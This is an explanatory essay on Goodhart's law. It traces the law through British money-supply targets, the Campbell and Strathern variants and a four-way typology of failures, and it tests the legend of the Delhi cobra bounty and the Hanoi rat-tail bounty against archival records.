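# Goodhart's law: how rewarding an imperfect measure distorts behaviour, with the cobra bounty and Soviet quotas

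## What goes wrong when a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once someone attaches rewards or penalties to it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who put a version of it in a footnote on monetary policy in 1975. Writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, economic planning and machine learning.

Suppose a company wants its telephone helpline agents to solve callers' problems. Finding out whether a problem stayed solved is slow and expensive, so the company counts calls answered instead. At first the count is a decent guide, because agents who answer more calls usually solve more problems. A typical agent answers eight calls an hour and solves six problems. Then the company starts paying a bonus for each call. Agents cut difficult callers short, some of those callers ring back, and every repeat call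 earns another bonus. A typical agent now answers fourteen calls an hour but solves five problems.

The company's *goal* is solved problems, which it wants whether or not it can measure them. The number of calls is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal because the two usually move together. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone attaches reward, punishment or selection to it. *Pressure* is how strongly people pursue the proxy. On the helpline it depends on the size of the bonus; elsewhere it may depend on how many options someone searches through, or how long an engineer trains a machine. The *gap* is the difference between the figure for the proxy and the gain in the goal, and here it grew from two calls an hour that solved nothing to nine. Cutting callers short is *gaming*, a real action that raises the proxy without serving the goal. Logging calls that never took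 place is *false reporting*, which an auditor could catch by checking the phone records, whereas the short calls would pass the same audit because they did take place.

### The British money supply

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists were arguing about whether the quantity of money in a country could guide policy. Much of the argument was about the demand for money, which is the amount that people and firms choose to hold given their incomes, the price level and interest rates. If that amount is predictable, a central bank can work out how much money is consistent with the growth in incomes it wants, treat any excess as a sign of inflationary spending, and raise interest rates until the excess is gone. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the Bank had no resident expert on the subject and gave him the job of checking whether the demand for money was predictable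 in British data.

The relation between money and incomes was fairly stable both for narrow money (M1), which leaves out time deposits, and for broad money (M3), which includes them. But Goodhart and Crockett (1970) warned in *The importance of money* that past figures reflected how the authorities had run policy, and that a steady ratio of incomes to money guaranteed nothing if the authorities changed "the rules of the game".

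British banks had worked under direct limits on lending more or less continuously since 1939, and the Bank of England wanted to remove them. It argued, partly from Goodhart's findings, that interest rates could replace the limits if the demand for money was stable and responded to those rates. The Treasury feared a credit explosion but gave way. The Bank published its plan on 14 May 1971, and Goodhart later described it in *Competition and credit control* (2015) as a decisive break with the old system.

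The relation for broad money failed within a couple of years. In a Bank of England study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche (1974) fitted equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, predicting money holdings from real income, prices, interest rates and the previous quarter's holdings, and then compared the forecasts with the next ten quarters. The M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten, and in eight of those it missed by more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. The M1 equation missed by that much only twice. Over the whole period M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

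The reform ended an agreement under which the big banks all paid the same low rate on deposits. The banks then bid against one another for large sums and issued certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money lodged at a bank for a fixed term. Firms moved savings into these better-paying deposits, so M3 rose with no matching rise in spending. At times the rate on large deposits rose above the rate at which the best customers could borrow. Those customers took out bank loans and put the money straight back on deposit, a trade that bankers called round tripping. This added to M3 even though none of the borrowed money was spent.

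Two of Hacche's comparisons suggest that the M3 equation did not fail simply because of the period's oil shock and property boom and bust. The equation for M1, which excludes the deposits banks were competing for, held up much better. Canada had also freed its banks in a similar way in 1967, well before the oil shock, and its money figures went similarly astray over the next two years. Critics argued instead that policy was too loose and had left people with more money than they wanted to hold. Hacche answered that such an excess should have appeared in M1 too. Goodhart also thought policy "far too weak" in hindsight, and M3 did surge before inflation did, so a jump in broad money was still worth worrying about even though the equation had failed.

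Goodhart drew the general lesson at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first to mention the law. He had noticed the same breakdown in other countries, usually worst in whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to watch. He proposed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". His encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. That assessment seems right, since the remark describes a pattern that a well-placed insider saw across several countries in a few disturbed years. M3 was not yet a formal target in Britain, where the government published none until 1976.

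The proper test came afterwards. At the end of 1973 the Bank had introduced a scheme known as the corset, which restrained the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. It worked well at first. When the Bank brought it back in 1976 the banks were readier for it, and they arranged credit through channels that the deposit figures did not cover. The Thatcher government then made a target for broad money the centrepiece of its economic strategy, and removed the corset in the summer of 1980. The hidden credit came back onto the banks' books. Broad money rose by nearly 5% in a month, more than double what the Bank had forecast. It went on growing fast in the early 1980s, yet incomes did not surge after it, and inflation fell at about the rate the government had hoped for. Goodhart attributes the fall to high interest rates, a strong pound and the government's confrontation with the unions. So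 the government missed its target and reached its goal. Central bankers elsewhere were having similar trouble, and one of them quipped that they had not left the monetary targets, the targets had left them. (Goodhart has credited the joke to two different governors of the Bank of Canada.)

At about the same time, the American economist Robert Lucas made a more theoretical version of the point. People adapt to a policy, so a relation estimated under one policy is a poor guide to what will happen under another. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument and adds that authorities who have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures by the people they regulate.

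### Campbell, Hoskin and Strathern

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea through social statistics. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). His example, from 1976, was the school achievement test. Scores may be a good measure of what pupils know when teaching aims at general competence. When the scores become the goal, they stop being a good measure of pupils' knowledge, and the teaching gets worse too.

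Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell probably preceded Goodhart, because versions of Campbell's statement go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that Campbell arguably came first, and Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) also puts him first, with each man working independently. The dates favour Campbell, but they only settle who deserves credit if the two men said the same thing, and their statements differ slightly.

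In 1996 Keith Hoskin, in a book chapter on accountability, gave Goodhart's name to the maxim that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it into the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities, and the sentence arose from a point about examinations. The more everyone expects to leave with an upper second-class degree, she observed, the less anyone can learn from that degree about a particular student.

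The name "Goodhart's law" now covers three different statements. Goodhart's own is about a relation between two quantities that a forecaster had relied on, and it can hold even if nobody cheated and the economy did not suffer. Campbell's is that people corrupt the indicator and damage the work it was supposed to monitor. Strathern's is about the usefulness of the measure itself, and it can hold even when everybody behaves well. If every student in a university works harder and honestly earns an upper second, the degree class no longer separates one student from another. It has become a bad measure in her sense, even though the students have learned more than they otherwise would have.

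### Four routes

The cases also differ in what causes the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation, the push for a higher score. They sort these effects by cause into four types, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant.

*Regressional* effects come from luck. In the simplest case, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy partly selects for a high error. For example, if a firm tests 200 applicants and hires the top scorer, that person is probably able and probably also had a good day, so their work will usually fall somewhat short of their score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is often mild, though, and the top scorer is still likely to be a better hire than an applicant picked at random.

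*Extremal* effects appear when pressure pushes the proxy beyond its observed range. Among helpline agents who answer six to ten calls an hour, the faster ones may well solve more problems, but an agent who answers forty has no time to hear what the problem is. Sometimes the observed relationship between proxy and goal was only an approximation, as when a short stretch of a curve looks straight. In other cases the relationship was correct within the observed range, but different conditions apply outside it. Wind speed, for instance, follows one relation to height near the ground and another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

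*Causal* effects come from the act of intervening. High marks normally go with learning because learning produces them, but a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises them without teaching anyone anything. This breaks the connection between marks and learning, even if the teacher understands that connection perfectly well. In a milder case, coaching in exam technique can raise a class's marks on two different tests and leave a pupil's mark on one a weaker guide to their mark on the other.

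*Adversarial* effects require a second party with its own aims. The helpline company pays by the call, and its agents, who care more about the bonus than the callers, hang up early to raise their count. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had conflicting aims and exploit their knowledge of the measure from agents whose aims changed because the regulator offered a reward. They borrow the name "cobra effect" for the second case, after a bounty on snakes that the British supposedly offered in colonial India.

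The types often occur together, and the British episode mixes at least two. The breakdown in 1971 was mainly causal, because the authorities' own reform changed what a rise in M3 meant. The round-trippers wanted to profit from interest rates, and nobody was rewarding them for pushing up the money supply. The corset led to an adversarial breakdown, because it gave banks good reason to keep their recorded deposits down while the credit flowed elsewhere. The type of breakdown affects which remedies work. A longer test would remove some of the luck from hiring, but a more exact count of calls would not help callers who get cut off.

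### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who invoke Goodhart's law may mean that the proxy now reveals less about the goal than it used to, that the gap between the two has grown, or that the goal itself has got worse and everyone would have been better off without the target. People easily shift from one of these claims to another, but none of them implies the next.

Suppose every helpline agent adds exactly three pointless calls an hour. The gap between calls and solved problems grows by three, but ranking agents by calls is just as good a guide to who solves the most problems. If the company had instead offered a smaller bonus, a typical agent might have gone from eight calls and six solved problems to ten calls and seven. The gap would have grown from two to three, but callers would have got better service. The number of solved problems fell below the original six only with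 the large bonus, when agents took fourteen calls and solved five problems.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes the same separation mathematically. In its "benign" case, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero as the pressure rises, but the goal keeps improving. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which the goal stalls or collapses.

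Each claim also needs its own evidence. To show that a proxy has become less informative, one has to compare how well it tracked the goal before and after it became a target. To show that the gap has grown, one needs a measure of the goal that does not depend on the proxy. To show that the goal got worse because of the target, one needs all of this evidence and an estimate of what would have happened without the target, which is much harder to get.

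British monetary policy supports the first two claims. M3 stopped behaving as the equation predicted, and it grew much faster than incomes. The evidence that the goal itself suffered is weaker. The Bank lifted its controls partly because of the equation, and a boom and high inflation followed, but so did an oil shock, and by Goodhart's own account policy was too loose. In the 1980s inflation fell even though the target had failed. Every later case needs testing against all three claims, especially the cobra bounty, which is famous because the reward supposedly left people with more snakes than before, and harm to the goal is the hardest of the three to prove.

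## The cobra bounty in British India

The German economist Horst Siebert made the cobra story famous with his 2001 book on mistakes in economic policy, *Der Kobra-Effekt*. In the usual telling, British officials in colonial Delhi thought the city had too many cobras and offered cash for each dead one. Residents killed a great many, but some then began to breed cobras for the money. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their worthless snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than it had at the start. People now use Siebert's term, the *cobra effect*, to describe any incentive that makes the original problem worse.

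Accounts of the bounty differ in their details. On the American podcast Freakonomics in 2012, Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor, attributed the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever" and said officials paid for skins. He said the release of the cobras made Delhi's cobra problem worse "by a few orders of magnitude". A blog post, The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012), repeated this version without comment. *Individual integrity and public morality in scientific publishing* (2022) calls the anecdote "likely apocryphal" and describes people carrying dead cobras to the city hall of New Delhi, a city the British founded only in 1911. None of these versions gives a year, a rate of pay or the name of an official.

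### Hunting, breeding, cancellation, release

The story has four steps, and each would prove something different.

The goal of the bounty was fewer deaths from snakebite, and the proxy was the number of dead snakes that people handed in. Killing a cobra in somebody's garden helped with the goal and also raised the count, so the bounty would have worked if people had only hunted.

Breeding cobras for the bounty would be gaming the measure, because killing a farmed snake raises the count without making anyone safer. The count would become an increasingly poor guide to the number of wild cobras. But the city would not yet have more snakes at large than before. The treasury would be losing money, and the main people in danger would be those keeping cobras at home.

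Cancellation would show only that officials had noticed, or had run out of money.

The moral of the story depends on the breeders releasing their cobras. The bounty could have made the cobra problem worse only if they freed more cobras than the hunters had removed. For the population to grow by Mehrotra's "few orders of magnitude", the breeders would have had to hold at least a hundred times as many cobras as lived wild in the city.

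### Madras and Bangalore, 1872–73

British India had a serious snake problem. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a physician who headed the India Office's medical board and was the leading authority on Indian snakes, estimated that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year. Doctors had no antidote. One of them, John Shortt, had offered 500 rupees for a remedy that worked, but nobody ever won the money.

*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, gives the fullest account of what officials did next. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, which governed much of southern India, offered two annas (threepence) for every poisonous snake. Bombay had already been paying rewards for more than fifteen years. People claimed the Madras reward for 74 snakes in March 1872 and for 425,057 in March 1873. Over the year the government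 paid out £15,728, which at threepence each comes to about 1.26 million snakes.

The rise could have happened without anyone breeding cobras, although it looks suspicious. News of the reward took time to spread, and a newspaper at the time estimated that the total would have been three times higher if people in every district had been equally keen. Twelve months is also too short to raise a cobra from egg to adult.

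On 28 May 1873 the Madras government restricted the reward to cobras and halved it to one anna. In September the *Morning Advertiser* of London, drawing on a medical weekly, suggested that the government had found snake-killing too expensive. It also reported an allegation that "some of the natives used to breed cobras on purpose" for the reward. The newspaper doubted this because so much of the province was uncultivated scrub that there seemed to be no limit to the number of snakes people could catch.

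The Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the government acted because of cost, not fraud. That is probably right, although the newspaper was itself guessing at the government's motives. The order also supports this conclusion, because Madras kept paying for cobras and stopped paying for every other snake, which would have been strange if officials believed that people were breeding cobras.

In the same year, Dr Edward Nicholson tried a bounty in Bangalore, which the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes from the official correspondence. He began at eight annas a cobra. As word spread, one group of villages sent in bags holding as many as twenty cobras at a time. When he cut the rate to three annas, far fewer cobras arrived.

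Nicholson's report contains a better argument against bounties than the Delhi legend does. He wrote that a low reward would make no perceptible difference to the number of cobras, while a high one would send people looking for cobras "in distant places" and lead them to keep the snakes alive until they could sell them. The government could spend without limit, he argued, and cobras would still be "nearly as plentiful as ever in Bangalore".

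This kind of gaming requires no breeding, because a cobra from fifty miles away earns the same reward as one from under a Bangalore doorstep. Keeping the snakes would have been cheap, too, since cobras can go weeks or even months in captivity without food or water, according to Fayrer, in *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India* (1893). Nicholson predicted this gaming but did not report catching anyone doing it. He recommended leaving local people to kill cobras or not as they pleased, and the Chief Commissioner of Mysore agreed.

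### The rumour reaches the government

Bengal's first trial went badly for more ordinary reasons. In December 1874 the *Friend of India and Statesman* called it an "almost complete failure". Most divisions reported no cobras, and others reported 3, 11 or 21. The trial had run for six months from November, outside the snake season. It paid two annas, about what a labourer could earn in a day of regular and much safer work. In Howrah district people had to catch the cobras alive and carry them for several hours to a government station.

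Two years later an English local paper, the *Driffield Times*, reported that people in Bengal had killed 82,391 cobras in 1875. It repeated an insinuation that Indians had reared nine-tenths of them in their back yards, which would mean more than 74,000 snakes. The Friends of Snakes Society considers it absurd to attribute the increase from a few dozen cobras to 82,000 to breeding. The increase has two more ordinary possible explanations. A scheme that runs all year includes the rainy season, when flooding drives cobras into walls and houses. Bengal had also raised its reward to four annas by 1878, double the rate in the failed trial.

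By then the idea had reached the government of Bombay. In a resolution of 23 April 1877, it reviewed the previous year's returns, which included 140,828 snakes killed in the district of Ratnagiri and 9,980 in neighbouring Satara. Although snakes were still killing far more people than other animals were, the government rejected a higher reward because there could be "little doubt" that it would "put a premium on breeding them". The resolution named no breeder and cited no inquiry. Its claim was a reasonable forecast of how people might respond to more money, but not evidence that anybody had bred snakes for the reward.

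Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people in Satara and Ratnagiri were breeding snakes for the reward. The society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, thought it "highly improbable" in a letter printed in its journal as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). As far as Phipson knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. The two local vipers would have needed a carefully built snake house, and the krait, the only other dangerous species, was uncommon there.

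Phipson also offered an explanation for the rumours. "Junglemen" often picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were poisonous. He thought the government should encourage this. He said it was also quite possible that people sometimes kept pregnant saw-scaled vipers, which were very common in Ratnagiri, and claimed for the young as soon as they were born.

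This reply was an opinion, sent by letter, from people who knew the local snakes well, though the Friends of Snakes Society presents it as an expert investigation with an unequivocal result. Zoos and snake farms breed cobras today, so Phipson's point about confinement reflected what people then knew how to do. The journal did not consider the matter settled. In a closing remark that the Society does not quote, it noted that district officers often mentioned rumours of such practices, and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better".

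Fayrer did not settle the question either. In a note of November 1891, he called breeding a "futile" objection to rewards, arguing that poisonous snakes grow too slowly for raising them ever to pay. The Home Department in Calcutta sent the note to the provincial governments. The following March, Fayrer read a paper on snakes in London, and Surgeon-General W. B. Beatson, who had spent thirty years in India, told the meeting that rewards led people to keep and breed snakes. "That would not pay," Fayrer answered. Beatson replied that he had heard of it happening.

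That is hearsay, but it is the closest thing to testimony in the record. Beatson had just told the same audience that he could count on his fingers all the poisonous snakes he had ever seen at large. Fayrer kept to his view and said the real waste was paying for harmless snakes. Outside official circles, the idea had become a joke. Mark Twain wrote in his autobiography that the best way to increase the number of snakes in India was to pay a bounty on them.

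### Would breeding have paid?

A villager in Madras in 1872 probably had little reason to breed cobras for the bounty. Handing in an adult cobra earned two annas, a day's pay according to the Bengal newspaper. Breeding from it meant giving up that money, catching a mate, feeding both snakes and risking a bite that no doctor could treat. The young then needed feeding for years before they were full-grown, and each would bring in only another two annas. Villagers could earn the same bounty by searching woodpiles for wild cobras, which they did not have to feed. Nicholson estimated that there were about 1,000 cobras to the square mile around Bangalore.

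Many provinces paid even less. Fayrer printed the official returns for 1889, and dividing the rewards by the number of snakes gives the average payment.

| Province, 1889 | Deaths from snakebite | Snakes destroyed | Rewards (rupees) | Annas per snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombay | 1,080 | 433,795 | 7,848 | 0.3 |
| Punjab | 915 | 68,501 | 8,232 | 1.9 |
| Bengal | 10,681 | 41,189 | 3,439 | 1.3 |
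| North-West Provinces and Oudh | 6,445 | 25,663 | 3,137 | 2.0 |
| Central Provinces | 1,063 | 1,395 | 558 | 6.4 |
| Madras | 1,587 | 340 | 49 | 2.3 |
| All India | 22,480 | 578,415 | 23,556 | 0.7 |

Bombay's officials had worried about breeding, yet Bombay paid an average of less than a third of an anna per snake. Such averages somewhat understate what a claimant received, because people did not claim for every animal they killed, as the historian Felix Eickelbeck notes in *Wilde Hunde und anderes „Ungeziefer“* (2015). Even so, breeding snakes for the bounty would have paid poorly.

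Some of the advertised rates were higher. The Friends of Snakes Society reproduces a list from Fayrer's *Destruction of life by wild animals and venomous snakes in India* (1878), which gives one rupee in the Central Provinces and two in the North-West Provinces. Two rupees was about sixteen days' pay, so breeding would have made more sense at that rate. But the averages for 1889 suggest that few people were collecting close to that much by then.

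Fayrer's argument assumes that a breeder has to raise each snake to full size, but a reward per head can be worth as much for a hatchling as for a six-foot adult. Phipson's junglemen seem to have understood this. A cobra lays twenty to thirty eggs, which hatch in any warm place. At two annas each, 25 hatchlings would bring in just over three rupees, or 25 days' pay, for finding one nest and waiting some weeks. The finder would not have to get cobras to mate in captivity, and eggs do not need feeding.

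This would have inflated the count without making the snake problem worse. A finder who smashed the eggs at once would have protected the village just as well but earned nothing. Waiting for them to hatch turned one find into 25 claims. Most young snakes die before they grow up, so those claims represented far fewer than 25 future adults. This widened the gap between the count and the real reduction in snakes, but the reward probably still helped a little, since without it many people would have left the eggs where they were.

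The pregnant viper is a purer case of gaming. Killing her on the day of capture would also have killed her unborn young, so keeping her alive until she gave birth added claims without removing any more snakes. Phipson saw "little or no harm" in it, and at Bombay's prices it can hardly have cost the government much.

### Dead snakes and human deaths

By 1890 some officials had concluded that the bounties were not working. Eickelbeck found in the archives that the government paid 213,689 rupees between 1879 and 1888 to have 3,684,935 snakes killed, yet the number of people killed by snakes hardly fell. It rose from 20,142 in 1885 to 22,134 in 1886, according to the notice *Snakes* (1888). Ten years later, snakes and wild animals together were still killing 24,335 people a year, according to the official returns in *Wild Beasts and Snakes* (1897).

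The number of dead snakes was a weak proxy for reducing snakebite deaths even before anyone tried to game it, so breeding is not needed to explain this failure. In 1889 Bombay supplied three-quarters of India's dead snakes but had only about 5% of the snakebite deaths, while Bengal supplied 7% of the snakes and had almost half of the deaths. The killing may have kept Bombay's deaths low, but the species probably differed too. Many of Bombay's snakes must have been saw-scaled vipers, which were abundant in Ratnagiri, whereas Fayrer quoted an estimate that cobras caused nine-tenths of human deaths. Eickelbeck says that telling snake species apart was among the campaign's biggest problems.

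The death figures were also unreliable. They covered only the cases reported to the police, and at Fayrer's lecture a former judge asked how many supposed snakebites were really poisonings.

Records from Madras allow a rough check on the last part of the legend. According to the British Library, recorded deaths from snakebite there doubled from 1,033 in 1871–72 to 2,094 in 1872–73, as the bounty took off. More careful counting by officials is a likelier explanation than a cobra effect, because recorded deaths from other wild animals also more than doubled, from 227 to 519.

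Madras, which had once paid for over a million snakes in a year, paid for only 340 in 1889 and none in 1890. Snakebite killed 1,587 people in 1889 and 1,424 in 1890, with no lasting rise in deaths as the bounty ended. If breeders had released large numbers of cobras in the meantime, the effect was no longer visible. This is a weak test, because a surge could have come and gone before 1889.

### What nobody has found

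None of this record is about Delhi. The city was then part of the Punjab, which paid two annas a snake in 1878, and the nearest figures are for that whole province. The number of snakes destroyed there fell from 68,501 in 1889 to 29,941 in 1890, and snakebite deaths fell from 915 to 834.

Nobody has produced a record of a breeding operation, a prosecution or a mass release anywhere in British India. The allegations of 1873, 1876 and 1892 were all about breeding, and none included a claim that the breeders released their snakes.

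Writers who have looked into the Delhi story tend to doubt it. The Indian economist Bibek Debroy wrote in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) that he had seen no evidence that it happened. In *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, Le Breton (2024) found "little evidence" for it and thought its popularity revealed something about the stories people choose to believe. Michael Vann, a historian who found records of people farming rats for a bounty in colonial Hanoi, told Freakonomics that he would rather call the phenomenon the rat effect.

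The Friends of Snakes Society has contributed the most to the case against the story, but it is not neutral, since it regards the tale as a racist caricature of Indians and wants people to stop using the term. Other sources agree with its documents where they overlap. The Society's quotations from Phipson match the printed journal. Eickelbeck, working separately in the archives, quotes a passage on rewards for elephants, leopards, bears and wolves from a Home Department file of January 1892, and the passage is consistent with the Society's description of Fayrer's note.

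Some of the Society's arguments are weaker than its documents. It claims that officials suspected fraud only over snakes, never over tigers or wolves. But Eickelbeck describes an official memorandum of 1874 on how to tell young animals apart, written because people kept passing off wolf-like cubs as wolves to collect the reward. This was not breeding, but it shows that officials had real cheating to worry about. The Society also argues that Fayrer's enthusiasm for bounties makes his denial more credible. If anything, it makes his denial less credible, because breeding was an objection to a policy he wanted to expand and he had a reason to dismiss it.

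The lack of records counts more heavily against a mass release than against small-scale breeding. A villager with a few snakes in clay pots would probably have left no trace in any archive, and the lack of prosecutions may only mean that nobody looked very hard. Small-scale breeding therefore remains possible, though it was unlikely to be common at those prices. A mass release in a large city would have alarmed residents and officials, and from 1875 the provinces filled in standard yearly forms on snakebite deaths, snakes killed and rewards paid, so somebody should have recorded it. Until a document turns up, the Delhi story is best treated as fiction, not as evidence that bounties backfire.

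### A city with a thousand cobras

Fiction can still make a useful thought experiment. An imaginary city has 1,000 wild cobras and pays for 2,000 dead ones in a year. Hunters caught 400 of these and breeders raised the other 1,600. The city has wasted most of its money, and the count of dead cobras is nearly useless as a guide to the number of wild ones. Yet only 600 cobras remain in the wild, ignoring wild births, so people are safer than before the bounty.

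Now suppose the city cancels the reward while breeders are holding another 700 live snakes. If they free all of them and the snakes survive, there are 1,300 cobras at large and the policy has backfired. If only 300 survive, there are 900, and the bounty has still done some good, though at far too high a price. The policy backfires only if the surviving released snakes outnumber the 400 that hunters removed, so proof of breeding, even on a huge scale, would not show that it had backfired.

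How the city ends the scheme also matters. It could buy the last 700 snakes at the old price and kill them, leaving 600 at large. But if breeders expected this, they would raise more snakes for the final sale. A safer course is to lower the price until breeding is no longer profitable but still pay something for each dead cobra, so that breeders earn more by handing in their remaining snakes than by releasing them. Madras did roughly this in 1873, whatever its reasons, when it halved the reward for cobras instead of abolishing it. If anyone there was breeding cobras, they could still have sold them for an anna each.

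## Rat tails in Hanoi and waste gas in the carbon market

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi offered a bounty on rats, and people bred rats to collect it. Unlike the Delhi cobra story, this one has a known date and rate of pay, and archival records support it. The historian Michael Vann was researching Hanoi's urban planning in the French colonial archives in the 1990s. He told Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018) that he got bored with tax and road documents and sent for a file on the destruction of animals in the city. It held 100 to 120 printed sheets of daily totals of dead rats, with almost no explanation. Vann pieced together the rest over several years from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

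### Sewers, plague and hired catchers

The French took Hanoi in the 1880s, rebuilt much of it, and gave it modern sewers in the 1890s. These mostly served the French Quarter, where the villas had flush toilets. The crowded Old Quarter, home to most of the Vietnamese and Chinese population, had little more than gutters. Brown rats arriving on ships and trains found the new sewers warm and free of predators. Some climbed the waste pipes and came out of the toilets in French homes.

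Bubonic plague was spreading through southern China and the ports of Asia at the time. Alexandre Yersin had identified its bacillus in Hong Kong in 1894, and four years later Paul-Louis Simond had worked out that rat fleas carry it. Health officials in Hanoi therefore had a sound reason to want fewer rats. They wanted to prevent plague and used dead rats as a proxy for progress.

The city began by hiring Vietnamese catchers to go down into the sewers. According to the sheets, they killed a few hundred rats a day at the start, in April 1902, and soon several thousand. On the Freakonomics podcast, Vann read out 7,442 for 19 May and a peak of 20,114 for 12 June. Retellings that follow an Atlas Obscura article by Shay Maunz, among them Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, put the peak at 20,112 on 21 June. Somebody probably made a copying error, but the difference is unimportant, and neither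 total can be taken as exact. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that colonial statistics of this kind, including the daily rat count, were "a best guess".

The more important question is who killed those rats, and the accounts differ. In Freakonomics and Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, both of which draw on Vann, the hired squads came first and the public bounty followed when they were failing to reduce the rat population. In the interview with Franceschini, Vann did not distinguish the two and attributed the hundreds of thousands of kills to the bounty.

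The squads do seem to have come first. On 9 June, three days before the peak that Vann read out, the head of the French administration in Tonkin reported that French residents kept meeting catchers who had climbed out of manholes, covered in filth and carrying hundreds of dead rats. People collecting a bounty on tails would not have needed to carry the bodies. So the peak of about 20,000 probably came from the hired catchers, and it is not evidence of how many rats people later farmed.

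By some accounts the city paid the squads by the rat as well, so catchers could have padded their totals with rats from outside the sewers, although nobody has reported that they did.

After the peak, the daily count fell to a few thousand, then a few hundred, then a few dozen, and the last sheet, in July, records no rats. The file contains no explanation, but the catchers went on strike that summer over foul and dangerous work, which could account for much of the drop. The zero is therefore not evidence that Hanoi had run out of rats.

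### One cent a tail

The city then opened the hunt to everyone. Most accounts put the reward at one cent a rat, though Vann has also said "a few cents". Officials did not want thousands of rotting rats delivered to city hall, so they asked for only the tails.

This rule was convenient but had an obvious weakness, because a rat can live without its tail. People handed in thousands of tails, and the authorities were delighted. According to Gilbert's interview, the authorities learned after about three months that tailless rats were running around just outside the city. People had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go.

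A catcher who did this earned the same cent as one who killed the rat, and the rat could go on to breed. Saigoneer reports that a single pair produces 35 to 70 young a year. But a catcher working alone in a sewer had little to gain from those young, because anybody could catch them. Farming rats was more profitable, because someone who kept them in a cage would own the whole litter.

A health official later visited a village on the edge of Hanoi, in an area Vann describes as a haunt of smugglers, and found people raising rats, cutting off their tails and taking the tails into town. Investigators also found a trade in rats and other rodents from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. Edward Nicholson had predicted similar farming of cobras in Bangalore.

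This evidence is much better than the Indian rumours. French officials were reporting the failure of their own scheme, which they had no obvious motive to invent, and they described farms as well as suspicions. But Vann does not say, at least in these accounts, how many farms there were or what share of the tails came from them.

### What happened to the rats and the plague

The French wanted to reduce plague, and paying for rat tails would do that only if the tails came from dead rats, the rats came from Hanoi, hunters killed rats faster than they bred, and a smaller rat population meant less plague. Cutting off tails and freeing the rats violated the first condition, and smuggling violated the second. Even honest hunting might have failed to meet the third, since the hired squads had killed enormous numbers of rats without lasting effect.

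Saigoneer reports no noticeable change in either rats or plague during the weeks of the bounty. Vann told the magazine that officials were furious to be spending money that was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". He may well be right, but nobody had counted the living rats before or after. As with the cobras, farming alone would not have put more animals at large. For the number at large to rise, enough farmed or smuggled rats must also have escaped, or the tail trade must have replaced hunters who would otherwise have killed their catch. Both are plausible, so it is reasonable to guess that Hanoi ended up with more rats, but the firm conclusion is that the number of tails stopped being a guide to the number of dead rats.

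The plague figures don't show whether the bounty affected the disease. By 1903 plague had infected 159 people and killed 110 of them, nearly all Vietnamese, and officials recorded another 263 deaths between 1906 and 1908. Infected rats kept arriving with cargo, including goods for a colonial exhibition that opened in 1902, so plague might have come with or without the bounty. The bounty may also have added to the risk by giving people a reason to handle and house the rats whose fleas carried the disease.

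The authorities later turned to isolating the sick, burning their belongings and often their houses, and seizing corpses. Vann told Franceschini that the authorities found these measures more effective. People hated the measures, which kept families from burying and honouring their dead in the usual way, and some families hid sick relatives from the inspectors.

### When it pays to produce what the bounty is meant to destroy

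Hanoi's farmers and the imagined cobra breeders faced the same calculation. Write *r* for the reward and *c* for the cost of producing one more tail, snake or other thing that earns it, including the trouble of handing it in. If nobody checks where it came from, production pays whenever

*r* > *c*.

If officials catch a fraud with probability *p*, refuse to pay and impose a fine *F*, the condition becomes

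(1 − *p*)*r* > *c* + *pF*.

The left side is the reward a producer can expect to receive, and the right side is the production cost plus the expected fine. The size of the reward alone doesn't determine whether breeding is worthwhile. A day's pay was probably too little to make cobras worth breeding, but one cent was enough for rats, which mature within a few months and live on scraps. The tail rule lowered *c* further, because a farmer could cut off the tails of the breeding pair, collect two cents, and keep the pair.

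A bounty that works can shift people from hunting animals to breeding them, even if nobody becomes less honest. As hunters thin out the wild animals, each remaining one takes longer to find, while breeding takes no more effort than before. An official who raises the reward to keep the hunters interested also raises the return on breeding.

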